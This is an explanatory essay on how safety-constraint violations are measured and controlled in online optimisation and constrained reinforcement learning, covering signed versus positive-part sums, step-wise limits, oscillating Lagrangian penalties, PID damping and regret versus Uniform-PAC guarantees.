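Offsetting has a longer history in online convex optimisation. In each round, a system makes a decision, such as how much power each generator should produce, and learns its cost only afterwards. ("Convex" means, roughly, that the cost functions are bowl-shaped, so a search that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest point.) Regret compares the system's total cost with that of the best single decision for all the rounds. Yu and Neely (2016), in *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations*, note that nobody could have known this decision in advance, because it depends on the future. The aim is to keep the system's total cost from being much higher than that decision's.

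The standard method adjusts the decision a little after every round and, if the result breaks a constraint, moves it to the nearest permitted point. When the constraints are complicated, finding that point means solving an optimisation problem in every round. In 2012, Mahdavi, Jin and Yang avoided this by letting individual decisions break the constraints. They required only a long-term constraint, which says that the signed sum of violations must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Because the sum is signed, rounds that meet a constraint with room to spare offset rounds that break it. Up to constant factors, their method kept regret below √T and the signed sum below T^(3/4). The original reason for allowing offsets was to save computing time, which has little to do with how harms combine.

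Yu and Neely's method kept regret at √T and held the signed sum below a fixed ceiling, however long it ran. It requires at least one decision that satisfies every constraint with room to spare. A system can stay under such a ceiling and still keep breaking the constraints, though their phrase "finite constraint violations" could suggest that it eventually stops. In the oscillating record, the signed sum alternates between 10 and 0, so it would never exceed 10 even though the system went over the limit every second month. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, conclude that results based on the signed sum apply only where the constraint is cumulative by nature.

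### Squaring the excess

Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, ruled out offsets and also gave large excesses more weight. With g(xₜ) for the amount by which the decision in round t exceeds the limit,

squared violation = ([g(x₁)]₊)² + ([g(x₂)]₊)² + … + ([g(x_T)]₊)²

One month with 20 events too many adds 400 to this sum, while twenty months with one event too many add only 20 in total. This makes sense if harm rises faster than the excess, as when a support team can handle one extra emergency but not twenty.

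For small, persistent excesses the squared sum is the more lenient measure. Suppose that each of 10,000 rounds exceeds the limit by 0.1. The positive parts add up to 1,000, but their squares add up to only 100. This is the worst case for converting one measure into the other, because for a given squared sum, the plain sum is largest when every round has the same excess. In general,

positive-part violation ≤ √(T × squared violation)

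so a squared sum of √T guarantees only that the plain sum is at most T^(3/4). In the other direction, if no excess can be larger than F, the squared sum is at most F times the plain sum. For this reason, Yi and colleagues regard the plain sum as the stricter of the two.

Yuan and Lamperski also bounded the violation in any single round, which a long-term constraint cannot do. For one smooth constraint, a first decision close to the permitted region and a long enough run of T rounds, no round exceeds the limit by more than a constant times 1 ÷ T^(1/6). This bound shrinks slowly, since a run must be 64 times as long to halve it.

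Yuan and Lamperski illustrated offsetting with a small experiment. In each round the system picks a point on a plane, and the loss depends on that point and a random direction. The permitted points form a diamond around the origin, where |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. The two ran each method for up to 20,000 rounds on ten random sequences of losses. With the 2012 method, the points swung widely back and forth across the edge of the diamond. Points well inside the diamond cancelled those outside, so the signed sum was very small even though the positive-part sum was very high. Their own method, which penalises only the clipped excess, followed the edge closely until it reached the best permitted point.

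A third method, from 2016, stayed outside the diamond most of the time and had lower regret as a result. It would have looked good on regret alone, like the robot that takes the short route. The experiment has only two dimensions and a made-up cost function, so it does not indicate how common such swings are in practice. But it does show that a real algorithm, not just an invented sequence of numbers, can have a signed sum close to zero while repeatedly breaking its constraint.

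### The position of the bracket

Both measures are still in use, and their names do not reliably distinguish them. Yi and colleagues use "cumulative constraint violation" for the positive-part sum. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, use the same phrase for the signed sum and call the positive-part sum "hard" violation, which others call "strong" or "cancellation-free".

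A plus sign in the formula is no guarantee either. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) reports a violation with the following form, where C̄ᵢ is the average cost of the 48 episodes in batch i, d is the limit and n is the number of batches:

48 × [(C̄₁ − d) + (C̄₂ − d) + … + (C̄ₙ − d)]₊

The total is clipped only after the batches are added, so batches below the limit still offset batches above it. The plus sign only changes a negative total to zero. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) defines one measure that adds rounds before clipping and another that clips each round before adding. The first is its long-run measure. The second, its per-round measure, still adds the different constraints within a round before clipping, so slack on one constraint can offset an excess on another in the same round. Efroni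 and colleagues avoid this by calculating the violation of each constraint separately and reporting the largest.

Yu, Lee and Lee choose the measure according to how the constraints arise. If an adversary may choose the constraints, they use the positive-part sum and compare the system with a decision that satisfies the constraint in every round. If the constraints vary at random, they use the signed sum and compare the system with a decision that satisfies the constraint only on average. Even that decision will exceed the limit in some rounds by bad luck, so its positive parts could grow indefinitely. This is the same problem as with small monthly counts, and it is a sound reason, unrelated to computing time, to use the signed sum.

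### Offsetting between steps

Positive-part violation stops one episode from offsetting another, but steps within an episode can still offset each other, and so can the possible outcomes of a random policy. In the robot example, the best permitted policy chooses between the routes at random. Its expected cost is exactly 2 in every episode, so its positive-part violation is zero. The robot that takes the short route every fourth episode on a fixed schedule takes the same number of unsafe steps on average, but its positive-part violation is 6 per cycle.

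Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, applied the limit to each step instead. They give every state s (the robot's situation at a given moment) a cost c(s) between 0 and 1, and call it unsafe if the cost is above a threshold τ. With H steps in each of K episodes and sₖₕ for the state at step h of episode k,

step-wise violation = the sum of [c(sₖₕ) − τ]₊ over all K × H steps

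A two-step episode with costs of 0.9 and 0.1 exactly meets a limit of 1.0 on the whole episode. If the limit is instead 0.5 on each step, the first step exceeds it by 0.4, and the safe second step does not reduce that violation.

Under this rule, a system has to avoid unsafe states and any state that could lead to one whatever the system does. A car that is too close to a wall to brake has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a crash. Xiong and colleagues call a state potentially unsafe if every available action carries some chance of leading to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. They identify these states by working backwards from the last step of the episode. Their main assumption is that the starting state is not potentially unsafe, so at least one safe policy exists, though the system doesn't know which one.

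It therefore cannot avoid all violations. Their algorithm begins by treating every state as safe and rules states out as evidence accumulates. With S states, A actions and T = K × H steps in all, its violation is at most of the order of

√(S × T) + S² × A × H²

ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do much better on every problem. Xiong and colleagues proved that if an algorithm always keeps its expected regret below a twenty-fourth of H × K, the largest possible reward, then on some problem its violation must grow at least as fast as √(S × T).

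The hard problems are the ones where unsafe states are only slightly over the threshold. If every unsafe state exceeds it by at least Δ, the first term of the bound becomes S ÷ Δ, which does not grow with the length of the run. It takes roughly 1 ÷ Δ² visits to tell that a state is over the threshold by Δ, and each visit adds Δ to the violation, so each unsafe state contributes roughly 1 ÷ Δ.

In the experiments, the new algorithm's reward approached that of the best policy that never enters an unsafe state. Three methods designed to limit total violation over an episode, including one from Efroni and colleagues, learned policies with low expected violation per episode. Those policies met the limit, which allows occasional visits to unsafe states.

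Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, extended this approach to costs that depend on the action as well as the state and can vary from step to step. Driving at 50 km/h may be safe on one road and unsafe on another. Their definition is

step-wise violation = the sum of [cₕ(sₖₕ, aₖₕ) − τ]₊ over all steps

where aₖₕ is the action taken. They too assume only that some safe policy exists from the starting state. Their bound on violation is of the order of H√(S × A × K) + S²AH². If every action over the threshold exceeds it by at least Δ, the first term becomes S × A × H ÷ Δ, and the violation grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

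Zuo and colleagues also calculated how many tries a system needs to recognise an unsafe action. An action that is over the threshold by 0.1 takes on the order of 1 ÷ 0.1² = 100 tries. If an action is harmless in itself but leads, one time in 1,000, to a state whose only action is over the threshold by 0.1, the number of tries rises to 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. Rare paths to danger therefore account for most of the tries that learning requires. The system also loses reward while it finds these paths, and Zuo and colleagues proved that some of this loss is unavoidable.

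A still stricter standard requires every episode, including the first, to meet its limit. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) achieves this with high probability, but only if the designers supply a policy they already know is safely below the limit.

These papers apply the threshold to the average cost of a state or action, but a log contains only outcomes. If overseers applied a threshold of 0.01 to each interaction in the four records, every unsafe event would exceed it by 0.99, and the other interactions would add nothing. The table shows how the scores depend on the period within which good stretches can offset bad ones, with the limit held at 1% of interactions.

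| Period | Limit per period | Steady | Early harm | Oscillating | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two months | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 24 |
| One month | 10 | 0 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| One interaction | 0.01 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The measure cannot distinguish the four systems when the period is either the whole run or a single interaction. Over the whole run, all the good and bad stretches offset each other, and for single interactions the measure is almost the same as the total number of unsafe events. The oscillating system's positive-part violation falls from 50 to 0 when the period changes from one month to two, even though its behaviour stays the same. A reported positive-part violation is hard to interpret without the length of the period.

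### Offsetting between people and requests

Good results for some users can also hide bad results for others in the same period. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 interactions a month and a limit of 10 unsafe ones. If 8 of the 100 interactions about medicines are unsafe and 2 of the other 900 are, the chatbot meets its limit even though 8% of its interactions about medicines are unsafe.

In a study by Pandit and colleagues, a supervisor chooses a controller for a drone before each flight. The drone should overshoot its target height by no more than 1.75 cm, averaged over 600 combinations of starting state and load. Even if the supervisor's policy meets this limit in every round, the drone can overshoot by more than 1.75 cm with some loads because smaller overshoots with others bring down the average. A second version of their measure applies the limit to each combination separately, which requires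 a safe enough controller for every combination.

The same issue arises when training language models. One common approach uses a cost model, which gives unsafe responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores, and requires the average score to be below zero. Very safe responses can then offset unsafe ones, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls "safety compensation". With a limit on the average, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training. When the researchers replaced negative scores with zero before averaging, only a few per batch were unsafe. These results come from training batches rather than live use, and depend on which responses the cost model scores as unsafe.

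*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends a limit on the average, arguing that enforcing safety for each response would mean optimising against the worst possible response, which makes training brittle. This objection is weaker against the 2024 method, which averages the clipped scores instead of looking for the worst case. The 2025 method also clips at zero, but only after averaging, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones.

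### Where offsetting is legitimate

Good stretches can cancel bad ones when the limit is a budget. Yu and Neely mention energy and money, for which engineers often set limits as long-term averages. An advertiser who allows $3,000 a month loses nothing if the system spends $150 one day and $50 the next. Yuan (2019), in *Online Convex Optimization in Changing Environments and its Application to Resource Allocation*, likewise restricts on-average constraints to budget-type resources. In Yu and Neely's other example, data passing through a network, a quiet minute can clear the backlog from a busy one, but only if the backlog never exceeded the queue's capacity.

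Whether a clean period makes up for a dirty one depends on the pollutant. Warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide has accumulated, so a clean week can offset a dirty one. Smoke harms the people who breathe it that day, and cleaner air the following week does not undo the damage. Yuan and Lamperski simulated three generators with an emissions limit, using real electricity demand data. They wanted both a satisfactory average and a small excess at each step. Earlier methods produced substantial excesses at individual steps, and Yuan and Lamperski's method kept them much smaller.

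Good stretches seldom cancel the harm an AI system does in bad ones. A person who follows a chatbot's dangerous medical advice in January is no better off because it gave none in February. The signed sum can still be useful for comparing harm, since it ranks runs of equal length by their totals, but a score of zero does not prove that the system stayed within its limit. Positive-part violation suits cases where exceeding the limit causes additional damage, such as when staff can handle only ten events a month.

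Even when a limit is a true budget, unused credit should expire. Efroni and colleagues describe a family of methods that build up credit by following a known, acceptable policy and then use it to try riskier actions. With a limit of 10 unsafe events a month and no expiry, a system that had caused none for a year could cause 130 in the thirteenth month and still have a signed violation of zero.

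## Why do learning systems swing around a safety limit, and can this be stopped?

The oscillating system in the example causes 20 unsafe events one month and none the next. Real learning methods can behave similarly, including the Lagrangian method, probably the most common way to train a system under a limit. The swings occur because the policy and the method's adjustable penalty for unsafe events each change in response to the other.

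### How a penalty overshoots

The method keeps a penalty weight, λ, which sets how much reward an unsafe step cancels out. In each round of learning, the system runs its current policy and then updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η × (cost − limit), or 0 if the result is negative

Here η is a small number that sets the speed of the change. The weight rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. The system then shifts its policy a little towards actions with a higher penalised score:

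penalised score = reward − λ × (cost − limit)

Researchers call the policy the primal variable and the weight the dual variable, so methods that adjust both in small steps are "primal-dual" methods.

The robot from the earlier example can take a short route (8 unsafe steps, reward 10) or a detour (no unsafe steps, reward 6), and its limit is 2 unsafe steps per episode. Leaving out the limit term, which is the same for both routes, the short route is worth 10 − 8λ after the penalty and the detour is worth 6, so they are equally good when λ is 0.5. In this example, η is ⅛, and in each round the share of episodes on the short route changes by an eighth of the difference in value. The robot starts with half its episodes on the short route and λ at 0.5.

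| Round | Penalty weight | Share of short routes | Expected unsafe steps | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 25% | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0% | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0% | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 25% | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 50% | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 50% | 4 | 8 |

In round 1 the robot is 2 unsafe steps over the limit, so the weight rises by 2 × ⅛ to 0.75. The short route is now worth 4 and the detour 6, so the share of short routes falls by 2 × ⅛. This gives the robot the best permitted policy in round 2, but it doesn't stay there. The weight starts to fall only once the cost is below the limit, so it is still 0.75 and pushes the robot on to a policy with no short routes. The robot is overcautious for two rounds while the weight comes down. The weight falls too far, and the robot passes through the best policy again in round 5 on its way back over the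 limit. Round 7 is the same as round 1, so the cycle never ends.

The policy responds late because the weight λ is a running total of past excesses, which takes time to come down. This also explains why Lagrangian methods do well on signed violation. As long as λ stays above zero, the signed sum equals the change in λ divided by η. In the example, λ moves only between 0.25 and 0.75, so the signed sum varies by at most 0.5 ÷ ⅛ = 4, however many times the robot breaks the limit.

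In the example, the policy responds to the new weight. The swings can grow if both updates use the old values instead. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) analyses a simple problem of this kind. Each round multiplies the distance from the solution by at least √(1 + α²σ²), where α is the size of the update and σ is the smallest of the numbers that describe how strongly the two variables affect each other. This factor is always more than 1, so the system spirals outwards. With ασ = 0.1, the distance grows by at least about 0.5% a round.

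### The average policy and the latest policy

Over one cycle, the robot averages 2 unsafe steps and a reward of 7, the same as the best permitted policy. Most proofs for primal-dual methods concern this kind of average. They make it usable by defining a "mixture policy", which stores the policy from every round and picks one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and that the guarantee holds only on average over the random choice. In the example, the mixture policy has a one in three chance of picking a policy with twice the permitted number of unsafe steps.

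A system that learns in use runs its latest policy, not the mixture, so people who meet the robot in round 1 face 4 unsafe steps, and its caution in round 3 doesn't help them. The more relevant property is "last-iterate convergence", which means that the latest policy itself approaches the limit (or stays below it) and its reward approaches the best reward possible within the limit.

Averaging over repeated experiments can hide swings too. If two copies of the oscillating system are one month out of step, they average 10 unsafe events every month, just like the steady system. For this reason, *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) plots single runs instead of an average over many.

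### Regularisation

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) proved that an efficient primal-dual method can keep positive-part violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes, a question Efroni and colleagues had left open. The method regularises the Lagrangian problem by adding two terms, both multiplied by a small number τ. The first rewards the policy for its entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, which discourages sudden jumps to a single action. The second penalises a large weight λ, so that λ shrinks by a small fraction in every round and old excesses gradually drop out of the total.

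In the robot example, if the second term is used on its own and the weight loses 20% of its value before each update, the swings halve about every six rounds. But the cost settles at 2.8, above the limit of 2, because the weight now stays at 0.5 only if the cost stays above the limit. With a 5% loss, the cost settles at 2.2, but the swings shrink by only about a seventh every six rounds. Designers can compensate by setting a target below the real limit. With the 20% loss, a target of 1.2 would bring the cost to exactly 2.

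The same trade-off runs through the proof. Müller and colleagues measure the distance between the current policy and weight and the solution of the regularised problem. When the method can calculate exact rewards and costs, this distance after k rounds is at most

(1 − ητ)ᵏ × the initial distance + a term proportional to η ÷ τ

A larger τ makes the first part shrink faster but moves the regularised solution further from the real one. To bring both excess cost and lost reward below a small number ε, the researchers set τ in proportion to ε² and η in proportion to ε⁶. The number of rounds then grows as 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the guaranteed error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

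They then extended the method to an unknown environment, where the system must estimate rewards, costs and the effects of its actions from experience. Over K episodes, both positive-part violation and positive-part regret grow no faster than K^0.93, apart from logarithmic factors. This bound grows only slightly slower than K itself. At a million episodes, K^0.93 is about 380,000, while √K, the rate of Efroni and colleagues' slower planning methods, is 1,000. The result matters mainly because it rules out a cycle that continues forever at the same size, which no earlier proof for a primal-dual method of comparable efficiency had done.

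The researchers compared their methods with unregularised ones in a small random environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They tried six settings for each method and reported its best results over five runs. The unregularised primal-dual method kept swinging across the limit, while the regularised one's swings died down. But the unregularised methods scored better on signed regret, so ranking by that measure would have favoured methods that kept breaking the limit. The unregularised methods' regret in terms of reward could even be negative, because their policies were unsafe on average.

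This experiment shows that such swings occur, but not how common they are. Müller and colleagues made high rewards coincide with poor safety, because a system can easily meet a limit that doesn't conflict with its reward. They also chose the settings by trial and error. With the settings from the proof, the method needed many episodes before it showed any benefit.

### Methods with better guarantees

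A year earlier, *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had reached the much better rate of √K with a different approach, the augmented Lagrangian. This method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess, and chooses each new policy by solving the whole penalised problem instead of taking a small step. It therefore accounts for each policy's excess before that policy is run. If the robot starts with a weight of 0.25 and η is ⅛, its first policy takes the short route half the time. The weight then moves to exactly 0.5, and the second policy is the best permitted one.

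This speed requires more computation, because the system must solve the whole problem in every episode. The designers must also supply a policy that they know is below the limit and say how far below it is. The system runs that policy for an initial period to learn about its surroundings. The researchers consider this requirement realistic in many cases and give the example of a racing car, whose designers may already have a slow policy that stays on the track.

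Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, achieved a √K bound with an efficient primal-dual method by removing the running total. Their penalty weight is zero when the current policy appears to meet the limit and a fixed high number when it doesn't. The high value has to be large enough that a policy that breaks the limit never scores better than the best policy that meets it. With a weight of 1 in the robot example, taking the short route half the time scores 8 − 1 × 2 = 6, less than the 7 available at the limit. Setting this value requires knowing how far below the limit the safest policy can go. The bound limits the total excess over the run, but it doesn't prove that the latest policy settles down.

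More recent work has improved the guarantees for the latest policy. For systems that can calculate their rewards and costs exactly, Lu and colleagues reduced the number of policy updates needed to guarantee an error of ε from about 1 ÷ ε¹⁰ to 1 ÷ ε^3.5. Halving the error then takes about 11 times as many updates instead of 1,000. For systems that learn from experience in small environments, Tran and colleagues reduced the number of episodes from 1 ÷ ε¹⁴ in the 2024 analysis to 1 ÷ ε⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes instead of about 16,000.

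Both methods still rely on regularisation. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* combines it with a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as the system learns. In an experiment with 20 states, severe swings returned when the researchers removed the regularisation, so the margin alone was not enough to prevent them.

### Damping the penalty weight

Engineers have long dealt with a similar problem in thermostats and motors. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the Lagrangian update is what control engineers call integral control, because it responds to the sum of past errors. In one of their runs, the weight and the cost were a quarter of a cycle out of step, a typical sign of a badly tuned integral controller. They added two faster responses, to make a proportional-integral-derivative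 (PID) controller:

λ = K_P × current excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost

If the result is negative, the weight is zero. The three K values, called gains, set the strength of each response. The proportional term (K_P) starts to relax the penalty as soon as the excess shrinks, before the cost falls below the limit. The derivative term (K_D) responds while the cost is still rising towards the limit.

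The next table shows the robot's expected unsafe steps under the plain method, a version whose weight loses 20% each round, and a version with a proportional term half as strong as the integral term.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Lagrangian | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | never |
| Shrinking weight | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
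| Proportional term | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2 |

In this example, the proportional term removes the swings without moving the final cost away from the limit. Stooke and colleagues also tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated worlds from Ray and colleagues. The plain method produced swings, or an overshoot that took a long time to settle, in most of the environments. In the four they studied in detail, the proportional term reduced positive-part violation over the course of training for a wide range of integral gains.

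They also found that updating the penalty faster made the swings smaller and eventually removed them. This seems to contradict Müller and colleagues, who found that a higher learning rate made the swings more frequent but no smaller. The results probably differ because the 2024 primal-dual method uses one learning rate for both the policy and the penalty weight. Speeding up both takes the system through the same cycle faster, whereas speeding up only the weight lets the penalty rise before the cost has risen as far. But when the penalty updated very fast in the Safety Gym experiments, the weight jumped between extremes and the robots earned lower rewards.

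PID control is not guaranteed to work on a new task, and its gains need tuning. Ji and colleagues warn that the controller can cause swings if the proportional or derivative gain is too high. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* proposes active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to reduce this sensitivity. ADRC continually estimates how noise and changes in the policy are affecting the cost and corrects for them. The method also lowers the target gradually from the initial cost to the limit, deliberately tolerating some violations early on. The table shows the percentage of training in which the cost was over the limit, for two learning algorithms and two simulated driving tasks.

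| Algorithm and task | Plain Lagrangian | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |

The results for PPO have margins of error of 11 to 25 percentage points. With another algorithm, TD3, ADRC made little difference in RacecarGoal (71%, compared with 75% for the plain method). These percentages also don't measure swings directly, because a system whose expected cost was exactly at the limit would go over it about half the time by chance. The size of the violations is more informative. For TRPO in CarPush, the average excess was 10.5 with the plain method, 7.3 with PID and 3.4 with ADRC.

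Swings remain a problem in newer designs. Some methods use a neural network to set a separate penalty weight for each situation, so that a robot can be more careful near a hazard than in the open. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes the swings worse, partly because the network can wrongly extend a hazard's high penalties to safe areas nearby. One such method, Feasible Actor-Critic, had some of the lowest rates of unsafe steps in Zhang and colleagues' 2022 comparison, but its developers list swings during training as a main limitation. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the best weight for the current policy directly instead of moving towards it step by step. That weight would jump from one extreme to the other as the cost crossed the limit, so the method adds a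 squared regularisation term to make the change gradual.

### What the proofs assume

The 2023 and 2024 proofs for unknown environments require a finite number of states and actions, and the methods count how often the system has tried each action in each state. Counting is practical in a test environment with five states, but a language model's state includes all the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible texts of just four tokens, so the system would almost never see the same state twice.

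The proofs also assume that some policy stays below the limit by a margin, even if nobody knows which one. The guarantees weaken as that margin shrinks. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot with a limit of 10 unsafe answers a month, because the chatbot could stay well below the limit by refusing most requests. It fails if the limit is zero, because no policy can produce fewer than zero unsafe answers.

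Tran and colleagues replaced the table of counts with functions that generalise between similar states, so their guarantees don't depend on the number of states. But their policies have a simple mathematical form and choose from a finite list of actions. Tran and colleagues leave neural network policies and continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, to future work. So the guarantees don't cover most of the robots in Safety Gym experiments, where PID control has been useful without a proof.

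The work closest to language models is by Li and colleagues, who studied training that makes a model more helpful while keeping its average safety score above a threshold. They noted that developers release the latest version of a model rather than an average of all versions. Their method counteracts the rotation by predicting the next change in the policy and the weight and correcting each update to match. They prove that the latest version would converge to the best permitted one if training could choose any probabilities for the model's responses. For a real neural network, they prove only that it gets close. How close depends on the errors in estimating the updates and on how well the network can represent the best policy, so a model could still settle below its safety threshold.

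## Does a slowly growing total mean that unsafe behaviour stops?

Many guarantees for learning systems are "sublinear", which means that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode tends to zero. Violations can still continue forever. Suppose a system is unsafe in every episode whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16, ...) and safe otherwise. It has 100 unsafe episodes in the first 10,000 and 1,000 in the first million. The rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and keeps falling, but the unsafe episodes never stop because there are infinitely many perfect squares.

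If use of the system grows, the public may see no improvement. With one million episodes in the first month, three million in the second, five million in the third and so on, the system would cause 1,000 unsafe episodes every month.

Tran and colleagues point out that a sublinear total also doesn't guarantee that the latest policy is safe. If the designers stopped the example system after a million episodes and kept its latest policy, that policy would be unsafe, because a million is a perfect square.

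### Counting errors by size

In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) measure the reward lost in each episode as the gap between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the policy used. A regret bound limits only the sum of these gaps, so it doesn't distinguish a few large gaps from many small ones with the same total. In the paper's example of a system that chooses drug treatments, a few large gaps could be rare but severe complications, and many small gaps could be frequent but mild side effects.

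A PAC bound limits a count instead. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Let N(ε) be the number of episodes, in a run that never ends, with a gap larger than ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

PAC: N(ε) ≤ F(1/ε) for one chosen ε

Uniform-PAC: N(ε) ≤ F(1/ε) for every ε above zero at once

Here F is a formula that depends on ε (for example, as 1/ε²), the size of the problem, and δ, the allowed chance of failure.

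Three invented systems show the difference. The "recurring" system has a gap of 1 in every episode whose number is a perfect square and no gap in the others. The "stuck" system has a gap of 0.01 in every episode. The "fading" system has a gap of 1 ÷ (2√k) in episode k.

| | Recurring | Stuck | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gaps after 10,000 episodes | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Sum of gaps after 1,000,000 episodes | 1,000 | 10,000 | 999 |
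| Episodes with a gap above 0.1, ever | no end | 0 | 24 |
| Episodes with a gap above 0.005, ever | no end | no end | 9,999 |

After 10,000 episodes, the three sums are almost the same. The recurring system meets a regret bound of √T for T episodes, but it never stops making large errors. The stuck system meets a PAC bound for ε = 0.01 but never improves. Only the fading system meets a Uniform-PAC bound.

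### Why one guarantee does not imply another

Dann and colleagues proved that a system can stay within any regret bound that rises without limit, however slowly, and still make errors forever. The system runs the best policy until the bound has risen by another ε, makes one error of that size, and repeats. If each error has size 1, a bound of √T allows errors on episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. A bound of the base-2 logarithm of T allows them on episodes 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which makes 19 errors in the first million episodes. The logarithmic bound on step-wise violation from Zuo and colleagues therefore doesn't rule out endless violations.

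This construction is artificial, but some standard algorithms have a similar flaw. These optimistic algorithms add a margin for uncertainty to each action's estimated value and choose the action with the highest sum. In several of them the margin is roughly √(log T ÷ n), where n is how many times the system has tried the action. Once the system stops using a poor action, n stays the same while T grows, so the margin widens until the action looks worth another try. The system therefore retries every action infinitely often. Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, uses a margin of roughly √(log log n ÷ n), which doesn't widen while an action goes unused.

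PAC bounds have the opposite weakness. Many methods designed to meet them stop learning once their policy is within ε of the best, and then lose up to ε in every episode. Designers who know the length of the run can choose ε to suit it, but if the number of episodes that lose more than ε is capped at the order of 1/ε², the best regret bound that follows is still of the order of T^(2/3). For a million episodes, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

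The two kinds of guarantee can even be incompatible. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between option A, which pays out 60% of the time, and option B, which pays out 50% of the time. To meet a PAC bound with a small ε, it must eventually give up on B. Suppose it gives up on any option whose first five tries fail. If B instead paid out 70% of the time, the system would still give up on it in about one run in 400 (0.3⁵), and each of those runs would then lose 0.1 per round forever. Expected regret, which averages over all possible runs, would therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Any rule for giving up carries some risk of this kind, so no algorithm can meet a PAC bound for small ε and also keep its expected regret sublinear on every problem.

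Uniform-PAC avoids the conflict because it allows the guarantee to fail with probability δ. If a company runs 1,000 copies of a system that learn separately, and δ is 1%, the guarantee could fail for about ten of them. Uniform-PAC places no limit on the harm those ten do.

A Uniform-PAC bound implies a PAC bound for every ε, convergence to the best policy and a regret bound. The regret bound follows from sorting the gaps by size. If, for every ε, at most C/ε² episodes have a gap above ε, then the kth largest gap is at most √(C/k). Over T episodes, the gaps add up to at most 2√(CT).

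### From lost reward to safety costs

The definitions use only a list of gaps, so they also work if Δₖ is the positive-part violation in episode k. The sorting argument and the example of the recurring system still apply. The guarantee for UBEV does not, because the algorithm does not take costs into account. It tries unfamiliar actions because they might be rewarding, and some of them may be dangerous.

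Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, were the first to prove a Uniform-PAC bound for a CMDP that the system has to explore. They capped both the number of episodes that fall short of the best reward by more than ε and the number that exceed the cost limit by more than ε. The cap grows as 1/ε⁷, so halving ε multiplies it by 128. It also grows with the 25th power of the episode length. This implies a bound on total violation of order K^(6/7) over K episodes, which is about 139,000 for a million episodes, ignoring other factors.

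These are worst-case figures, and the method did much better in a simulation with 30 states, where it soon settled on the best policy while a primal-dual method from Efroni and colleagues kept oscillating. The proof, like most for primal-dual methods, covers only small environments. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) extended such bounds to systems that generalise between states, but only for reward. Kitamura and colleagues left the same extension for safety constraints to future work.

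Even a Uniform-PAC bound doesn't mean that violations stop. If the fading system's gaps are violations, the system exceeds its limit in every episode, though by less and less. This may be acceptable if the excess is a little extra heat in a motor, but it is less reassuring if the excess is a probability of serious injury, because small probabilities can add up to many injuries over a very large number of episodes.

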